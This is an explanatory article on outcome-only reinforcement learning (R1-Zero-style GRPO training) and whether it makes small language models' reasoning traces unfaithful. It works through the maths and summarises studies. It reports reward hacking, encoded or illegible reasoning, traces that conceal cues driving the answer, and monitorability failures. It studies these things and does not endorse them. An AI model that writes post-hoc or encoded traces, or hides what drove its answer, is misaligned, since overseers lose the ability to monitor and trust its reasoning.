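# Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning and Unfaithful Reasoning in Small Language Models

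## What is outcome-only training of small models, and when is a reasoning trace unfaithful?

Outcome-only reinforcement learning trains language models to solve problems. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training makes the whole response more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

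The text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People read traces to check solutions and to find out what influenced a model's behaviour. Both uses depend on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. A reward that ignores the trace does not directly encourage faithfulness, and researchers have been testing whether training with such a reward makes traces less faithful. Much of that work uses small models, with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), because a university group can afford to train them many times.

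### The R1-Zero recipe and its copies

The usual method comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. As *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes, the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text from sources such as web pages and books, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers would normally train such a model on many worked solutions before using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning, an approach now known as zero RL.

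Each question went into a fixed template describing an assistant that thinks before answering, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Two rule-based rewards, weighted equally, then scored the response. The accuracy reward compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

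The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and the expression equals 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The reasoning steps do not appear in it. They do appear in a process reward, which gives each intermediate step a score and adds the scores up. DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave up on them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and hard to judge whether a step was correct, and a learned judge of steps led to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being good.

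Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer. They were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese in a single trace.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run took 512 H800 processors about 198 hours, which the company priced at $202,000. Few academic groups could repeat that, and none could copy it exactly because DeepSeek had not released its training data or full settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of disclosure as the reason so many replications followed. Small versions were cheap, and researchers could publish everything about them and let others rerun them to check the results.

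In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model came from Qwen2.5, a family that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes with downloadable weights. The project page links to the full experiment log and reports that the cost was below $30 and that the model developed self-checking and search during training.

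On 25 January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described a similar run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. They used only 8,000 problems and saw long traces and self-reflection emerge. They also published their code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME from the same starting model after 27 hours on eight A100 processors. Some replications simplified the recipe further. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) dropped the format reward and gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The base model learned the required format anyway. *JustRL* (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with settings fixed throughout training, using half the compute of more elaborate methods.

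DeepSeek advised using large models. Its early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the responses became repetitive as they lengthened. Yet a later DeepSeek run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so small size alone does not rule out the method. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model, well beyond DeepSeek's original scale, and note that limited computing power has kept the vast majority of other studies to relatively small models.

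### GRPO, worked through on one question

R1-Zero and most of its copies learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO needs no such network. It samples several responses to the same question and scores each against the others, which saves a good deal of memory. If the $G$ responses earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

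$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right three times. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The group's mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}\approx0.484$. Each correct response has an advantage of $(1-0.375)/0.484\approx+1.29$, and each of the five wrong ones has an advantage of $(0-0.375)/0.484\approx-0.77$. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

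Training then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one of the three correct responses contains 300 tokens of reasoning and five tokens of answer, all 305 receive +1.29, including those in the step that solved the problem, an abandoned false start, and any irrelevant sentences. If a wrong response has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth, every token receives −0.77.

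The size of the resulting update varies between responses. DeepSeek's published version of GRPO averages over a response's tokens, so each token in a long response counts for less. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, since length dilutes the penalty. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions but still treats reasoning and answer tokens alike.

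### The KL penalty

Many recipes add a second term, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before training. With the penalty included, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(q,o)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|q)\big]$$

Here $R(q,o)$ is the reward for response $o$ to question $q$, while $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$. If $\beta=0.001$ and the log ratio averages 0.1 per token over 1,000-token responses, the divergence is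 100 and the penalty is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

Apart from the tag check, the comparison with the reference model is the only part of the objective that depends on the wording of the trace. It measures how closely that wording matches what the reference model tends to produce, but doesn't test whether the trace accurately describes how the trained model reached its answer.

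DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the text could change more than how far it could change in total. Liu, Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero. They point out that the penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it has already seen. A rule that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. Tang and colleagues keep the penalty in their first stage of training and remove it in the second. Studies that describe their training as R1-Zero-style can therefore differ in whether anything keeps the trace close to its original form.

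### Four ways a trace can go wrong

People use "unfaithful" loosely for several faults that can occur separately. The question "If three pens cost £2, how much do twelve pens cost?" helps to tell them apart. The correct answer is £8. The outputs below are invented.

A post-hoc trace is one the model writes after its answer is determined, so changing the trace would not change the answer.

> Trace: Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8.
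>
> Answer: £8.

This text contains no errors, so even careful reading would not reveal the fault, but an experiment can. If we cut the trace off after its first word, the model still answers £8 with the same confidence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had effectively decided before it began to write. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, attribute the fault to training that rewards accurate answers whether or not they depend on the trace. A post-hoc trace may be harmless for a sum this easy, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

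Concealment means leaving out something that drove the answer. Suppose the prompt also contains a mistaken note that the answer key gives £9.

> Trace: Four groups at £2 come to £8, and the shop adds £1 for splitting a pack.
>
> Answer: £9.

The note led the model to answer £9, but the trace never mentions the note. "Concealment" here means only this omission and doesn't imply intent. The trace may still have affected the answer, since the model might have answered £8 without the invented surcharge. Researchers plant hints like this note, known as cues, so that they know one thing that influenced the answer and can look for it in the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors.

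Some traces simply cannot be read.

> Trace: 12 → 四組, puis ×2, so so acht, fertig.
>
> Answer: £8.

A model may still rely on an illegible trace to reach its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues describe encoded reasoning, in which the model's progress depends on a private convention in the text, such as a pattern of punctuation or a codebook of substituted words. Deleting such a trace lowers accuracy, and so does paraphrasing it, because the paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but destroys the code. They distinguish this from internalised reasoning, in which the network computes the answer internally while writing text that does not express the computation. Any filler of the same length might then work as well. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a much milder problem, since a bilingual reader could follow the switch.

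The remaining fault is the one a schoolteacher would notice.

> Trace: Twelve pens make six groups of three. Six times £2 is £8.
>
> Answer: £8.

Both steps are false but the answer is right, so an outcome-only reward gives full credit. The reasoning is bad but not necessarily unfaithful. The evaluation instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, count a trace with errors as faithful if it truthfully represents a flawed but genuine line of reasoning. The same two steps could also be post-hoc, in which case the errors didn't matter because the answer never depended on them. Altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes might show which is the case, but counting errors will not.

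A trace can have one of these faults without the others, so a measurement of one is weak evidence about another. Yu and colleagues point out that a trace can be detailed and easy to check yet have no causal link to the answer, and that an answer can depend heavily on a trace that is vague or skips key steps. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer reading the trace can tell what influenced the model. In one of its two studies, there is causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but a monitor with full information about the task still fails. In the other, the monitor succeeds, but the faithfulness of the traces is unverified.

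### What counts as a base model

Strictly, zero RL starts from a base model, but many of the small-model studies start from an instruction-tuned or distilled model. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained on examples of requests and good responses. A distilled model has had supervised training on the output of a larger model. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled series by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model have therefore already learned patterns of reasoning from these examples before a study's reinforcement learning begins.

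Some papers use the term "base model" for a model that has already been fine-tuned. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on four A40 GPUs, for $42 and within a 24-hour limit. They call it a base model and say that they bypass supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it. After about 200 steps, its output became partly unreadable and partly non-English. We cannot tell from this experiment whether a tendency came from reinforcement learning or was inherited from R1.

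Yu and colleagues wanted to see how the reward changed a model's reasoning, so they chose instruction-tuned models that could already write out reasoning when asked: Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 at 3 billion. This design suits their question. It measures the effect of outcome-only training on traces that earlier supervision had shaped, but it doesn't test what happens when a model has to develop its traces from pretraining alone.

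Even an official base model may already answer questions and reflect on its work before reinforcement learning begins. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template to test whether they would answer or merely continue the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while the Llama and DeepSeek models did better with a template. On standard benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math scored about 60% higher with no template than with the traditional prompt of four worked examples. The researchers suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, which would make the base model resemble a fine-tuned one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a comparison of ten base models, likewise found that Qwen2.5 already followed instructions and reflected on its own work. Most of the small R1-Zero replications use Qwen2.5, so a post-hoc or careless trace at the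 end of such a run is evidence about the training only if someone also measured the model's traces before training.

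## How can a reward that checks only the answer change the reasoning?

A reward that checks only the answer still changes the reasoning trace, because training reinforces the whole response. Traces that tend to precede right answers become more common, but the model's behavior before this training and any other terms in the training objective also affect how the traces change.

An outcome-only reward can raise accuracy whether or not the answer continues to depend on the reasoning. Suppose a model responds to a question by writing one of two traces, A or B, equally often. It answers correctly with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, so its overall accuracy is 0.6. Training could raise that figure by making the model write A more often. The answer would still depend on the trace, since B would still usually lead to a wrong answer. Training could also raise it by making the model accurate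 after both traces. Replacing A with B would then not change the answer, so the trace would be post-hoc.

### Selection by success

GRPO's first update in this example favours A. With a large group of responses, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Responses containing A have an average reward of 0.9, so their average advantage is $(0.9-0.6)/0.49\approx+0.61$. Responses containing B have an average advantage of −0.61.

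Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version. They assume that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Let $p$ be the share of traces with correct reasoning, $s_1$ the success rate after correct reasoning, $s_0$ the success rate after incorrect reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a response with correct reasoning is

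$$\frac{(1-p)(s_1-s_0)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $s_1$ exceeds $s_0$, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common even though nobody checks it.

The only fact the proof uses about correct traces is that they succeed more often. It would apply equally to traces that contain a stock phrase, are twice the usual length or switch to Chinese, if those traces more often ended in right answers. The feature need not help produce the right answer. For example, a model might write "this confirms the result" mostly when its calculation has already gone well, and training would then make the phrase more common.

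How strongly training favours one kind of trace over another depends on the gap between their success rates. Wen and colleagues expect this gap to widen during training, as sound reasoning becomes more reliable and lucky answers become rarer, but the standard mathematics of KL-penalised training suggests that it should narrow. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one response with both a right answer and correct reasoning, whether they drew one sample or 1,024. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning in a fairly large model, but correct reasoning can still be post-hoc.

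### The optimum under a KL penalty

What follows is an argument from a standard formula, not an experimental result. Let $c$ be the trace, $a$ the answer and $R(a)$ the reward. For a question $x$, we look for the policy $\pi$, meaning the assignment of probabilities to responses, that maximises the KL-penalised objective, written out here as a sum over responses:

$$\sum_{c,a}\pi(c,a|x)\,R(a)-\beta\sum_{c,a}\pi(c,a|x)\log\frac{\pi(c,a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c,a|x)}$$

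*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative for each response to zero:

$$R(a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(c,a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c,a|x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(c,a|x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c,a|x)\,\exp\!\big(R(a)/\beta\big)$$

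where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. No other policy does as well. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which is largest only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The formula is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and notes that physicists know the same distribution as the Boltzmann distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

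The exponential factor depends only on the answer. Among responses that share an answer, it multiplies every probability by the same amount and leaves the proportions of the traces unchanged:

$$\pi^*(c|a,x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|a,x)$$

When the trained model answers correctly, it therefore writes the same mixture of traces as the reference model did when it was correct. For example, if half of the reference model's correct answers came with traces that skipped steps, half of the trained model's will too. This is one reason to expect the starting model's habits to survive training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks whose traces were clear enough before training for another model to recover the answer tended to have clear traces afterwards.

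The relation between trace and answer does change. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ after every trace. If the reference model succeeds with probability $s_c$ after trace $c$, the optimum succeeds with probability

$$\pi^*(\text{right}|c,x)=\frac{s_c\,e^{1/\beta}}{s_c\,e^{1/\beta}+1-s_c}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, this approaches 1 for every trace that ever led to the right answer.

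In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $e^2\approx7.39$. The odds of success after A rise from 9 to about 66.5, a probability of 0.985. After B they rise from about 0.43 to 3.17, a probability of 0.76. To find how often the model writes each trace, we add the weights of the right and wrong answers that follow it. A has a total weight of $0.5\times(0.9\times7.39+0.1)\approx3.38$ and B has $0.5\times(0.3\times7.39+0.7)\approx1.46$, so the model writes A about 70% of the time. Other values of $\beta$ give the following results.

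| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of trace A | Success after A | Success after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.985 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 1 | 1 |

The share of A levels off at 75% because 45% of the reference model's responses were A with a right answer and 15% were B with a right answer, a ratio of three to one. The gap between the success rates of A and B falls from 0.6 to zero. The same reasoning applies to an experiment that cuts the trace off and asks for an answer, because a shortened or empty trace is still a trace. If the reference model sometimes answered correctly from that point, the optimal model for a very small $\beta$ almost always does.

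The optimum doesn't switch entirely to A because, in this example, changing what follows the trace raises accuracy with less divergence. Always writing A, while answering as before, gives a divergence of $\ln2\approx0.69$ and an accuracy of only 0.9. The policy in the last row of the table has perfect accuracy and a divergence of $-\ln0.6\approx0.51$, of which about 0.38 comes from changing the answers and 0.13 from changing the traces.

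In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that altering hundreds of reasoning tokens should incur a larger KL penalty than altering a few answer tokens, because the penalty adds up over tokens. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because changing one early token can switch the model to another familiar line of reasoning with no further penalty. In the example, switching entirely to A incurs a penalty of 0.69 however long A is.

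Their proof also concerns a different reward, which favours whatever answer is most common among the model's own samples. Under that reward, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering 1 to almost every question, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose. A reward based on the true answer rules out this shortcut, since few questions have the answer 1. To earn that reward without using its trace, a model needs some other way to get from each question to the right answer.

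Real training also stops well short of the optimum. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $10^{434}$, so the formula predicts near-certain success even after a trace that led the reference model to the right answer once in $10^{400}$ attempts. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its exact optimum is somewhat different. The formula is a better guide to the direction in which the objective pushes the model than to where a run will end, and a short run may leave much of the answer's dependence on the trace intact.

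### What changes without a KL term

When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective is just the expected accuracy. Every policy that always answers correctly reaches the maximum, whether it writes A every time, B every time, or an empty or unreadable trace. The 75% in the table does not apply here because it depends on the penalty, which favors some equally accurate policies over others at any nonzero $\beta$, however small.

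Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring sequences and does nothing to preserve the model's original distribution. With an outcome-only reward, a vast number of sequences tie for the highest score, and the objective doesn't specify how the model should divide its probability among them.

The trace would become arbitrary only gradually, because training starts from the original model and changes it in small steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping a run once the model has moved a certain distance works as an implicit KL penalty, and that PPO's objective includes a limit on each step. GRPO uses a similar limit. But this limit applies to the change from a recent version of the model, so many small steps can still add up to a large change.

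Other parts of the training procedure can affect which of several equally accurate traces a model writes. Liu and colleagues identified a bias in GRPO towards short correct responses. Shared parameters also have an effect, because updates from other questions still alter the model's traces on a question it already answers correctly in every sample. No term in the objective reverses that change as long as the answers stay right. The traces can therefore drift, although we can't infer from this in which direction or how quickly.

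### Tasks that need the trace

The closed form assumes a model that can represent any policy, including one that gives the right answer after every trace. But a language model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. If those layers cannot compute the answer directly from the question, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. The sum about twelve pens probably needs no written steps, but the product of two long numbers might need many.

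To see how much this matters, suppose that the success rates in the example cannot change. A still leads to the right answer with probability 0.9 and B with 0.3, whatever the training. Only the choice of trace can then improve, and the optimum is

$$\pi(c|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)\,\exp(s_c/\beta)$$

The model writes A 77% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 95% at $\beta=0.2$, and the rate approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero. Accuracy cannot exceed 0.9, and the answer depends on the trace as much as before. So the same reward that makes the trace irrelevant in a model with unlimited flexibility makes a constrained model write the more useful trace more often.

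Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar result for "strategies", groups of traces that training strengthens or weakens together. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by a large enough margin relative to $\beta$, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy, despite the KL penalty. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO tends to concentrate on a single strategy over time. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its original mixture of methods. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that a strong penalty sometimes preserves the mixture in Qwen2.5-0.5B, though in one task it greatly reduced accuracy.

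Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyse a task that requires a trace. The model receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, and must output the endpoint of the chain containing that starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in a single step for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can do it by writing down each point in turn until it reaches the end.

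They prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches a simplified one-layer model to follow the chain in this way. The model must start with a slight preference for moving forward, and the training data must include enough problems that need only a few steps. Without such problems, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. A model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain also reaches the end and earns the same reward, with a much longer trace. In this proof, the course of training therefore favours the direct route, even though the reward does not.

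The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic problems in which the value of one variable depends on others. It reached 96.2% on the hardest problems after training on a mixture of difficulties, but only 52.9% after training on the hardest ones alone. In a version where the variables formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then calculating forward along it. This result agrees with the theory, but it describes what Qwen wrote and doesn't test whether changing a step would change the answer.

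Some tasks can be done in a single pass but are very hard to learn that way. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A small transformer can represent the calculation in a single pass, but learning it from answers alone appears to take an impractical number of examples. They pretrained small transformers on a mixture in which a minority of examples showed the running parity after each bit and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to answer correctly when they wrote out the steps and guessed otherwise.

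Suppose that such a model writes out the steps in a share $p$ of its responses. If we keep only the responses with right answers, all of those with steps remain but only half of the others do. The share with steps becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The share rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73% over three rounds of retraining on the surviving responses. The same filtering produced the 75% in the table, and it repeats each round because the direct answers never improve. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for a method that retrains a model on its own successful responses, with a reward that also checks the written steps. In their experiments, GRPO with a reward for only the final answer had the same effect, and the models went from guessing to solving the task as their responses grew longer.

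A similar change occurred in Llama 3.2 3B. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions, the model mostly gave short responses. During GRPO training with a reward for the answer and its format, it came to usually write worked solutions, and its accuracy quickly rose to that of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions for every problem.

Whether a task needs a trace therefore depends on what a particular model can compute, or learn to compute, without one. Yu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on the same tasks with and without reasoning. On tasks where training had produced traces that had little causal importance and were too vague for another model to use, the reasoning version ended about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the version that answered immediately. On the other tasks, it ended 18 points more accurate.

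## Do small models learn to settle the answer first and explain it afterwards?

After outcome-only training on puzzles, small models often give answers that barely depend on their reasoning traces. Whether the training caused this is less clear, because some traces already had little effect on the answers before training. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Yu and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

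### Forty tasks and one model

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and score the answers. The tasks include Countdown, 4×4 sudoku, matrix rotation, letter counting and triangle geometry. They did a separate training run for each task, with 20,000 examples, eight sampled responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The reward was a rule-based score for the answer, between 0 and 1.

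The researchers looked for tasks that the model could solve some of the time before this training, which left it something to learn. The results therefore don't cover problems that the starting model nearly always or never solved. The researchers also preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions, which a model can often guess correctly.

### Two measures of a trace

The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the trace short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after the question and only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

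$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else, so

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With logarithms to base 2, it cannot exceed 1.

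This example uses two invented traces of four steps each. The first multiplies 47 by 36. It splits 36 into 30 and 6, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, and adds the results to get 1,692. The second works out the price of twelve pens when three cost £2. Cutting the traces after each step, rather than after each token, keeps the arithmetic short.

| Trace cut after | 47 × 36: probability of final answer | Divergence (base 2) | Pens: probability of final answer | Divergence (base 2) |
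|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.620 | 0.92 | 0.003 |
| Step 3 | 0.60 | 0.141 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| Step 4 (full trace) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.37 | | 0.002 |

In the first row, for example, 0.05 and 0.95 average to 0.5, which has an entropy $H$ of 1. Each of the two probabilities has an entropy of 0.286, so the divergence is $1-0.286=0.714$. The answer to the multiplication depends on its trace, while the answer about the pens was nearly certain from the start.

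Using natural logarithms would multiply all these values by 0.693. Yu and colleagues don't state which base they used, so a CIR of 0.1 in their results could be 0.1 or 0.14 on the table's scale. The choice of base doesn't affect comparisons within their study.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can get the answer from the trace alone. A program first deletes the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then uses the trace to produce an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

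The trace "Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs £2" should score 1, because it contains everything needed to reach £8. "Find the number of groups and multiply by the price" should score 0, because the numbers are only in the question. The first trace could still be post-hoc. SR is also lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, since a trace can pass with steps missing. The choice of verifier made little difference, as scores from GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.97 with the original scores.

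### What happened to the traces

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that where CIR was close to zero, the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason. The trace came to matter more on other tasks, including Countdown, the puzzle that the TinyZero project used.

Across the tasks, the rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Squaring these figures shows that the initial rankings account for about 16% of the variation in final rankings for CIR and 38% for SR. The starting model's traces were therefore useful for predicting the result, but far from sufficient, especially for CIR.

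Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model was using its trace. The correlation between the gain in accuracy and the change in CIR was only 0.17, which could easily be chance, though for SR it was 0.57. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. When the gain was smaller, SR fell in 63% of cases.

Two of the tasks show the contrast most clearly. In one, a geometry problem, the model had to find the point where a triangle's altitudes meet, given the triangle's corners. After training, it tended to write the slopes, the equations of the lines and the calculation of their intersection. A reader could check each of these steps, and the answer depended on them.

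The matrix task gives a small grid of numbers and a list of operations to carry out on it in order. Accuracy on this task could rise while the trace shrank to a plan. In one example, the trained model listed the operations, which included removing a column, replacing the 8s with 6s and mirroring the grid along a diagonal, but didn't write out the grid after any of them. The sudoku traces also left out the intermediate steps. In one, the model said it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, but the trace ended there and the completed grid appeared only in the answer.

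The geometry result may be less reliable than it looks, because an appendix reports that CIR and SR fell on this task for the same 3-billion-parameter model, with a trace that ended as little more than an instruction to use a formula. However, that passage is about the study's other models, which also had low scores on many tasks, so the appendix may name the wrong model.

Yu and colleagues also tried five of the tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes GRPO's bias towards short correct responses. The traces remained similar and uninformative, so that bias is unlikely to be the main reason they are that way.

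### Training the model to answer directly

To compare training with and without reasoning, Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with a prompt that told the model to answer immediately. They opened the answer section right after the question and allowed no reasoning tokens. They kept everything else the same.

Reasoning did not improve accuracy on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, but it improved accuracy substantially on the other tasks. For classification, *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that training without explicit reasoning can work better than training with it, especially in smaller models.

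A low CIR shows that a trained model could do without its trace after training, but the trace might still have helped the model learn. The direct-answer control runs make that unlikely, since a model that never wrote a trace learned the low-CIR tasks about as well. These runs also fit the mechanism in which training improves the answer itself, so that the answer depends less on the trace.

The control supports the claim that the reasoning this model learned to write didn't help. That is narrower than Yu and colleagues' suggestion that models can solve these tasks without reasoning at all. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 with outcome rewards alone, but went considerably higher when the model had first studied enough worked traces. Good reasoning would have helped on those tasks, but the model didn't learn it from outcome-only training.

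A control of this kind also fails if the model can reason elsewhere in its response. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in a mode meant to skip their usual thinking stage. The reward depended on the final answer to mathematics problems, but the models could still write at length before answering. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the average response grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common.

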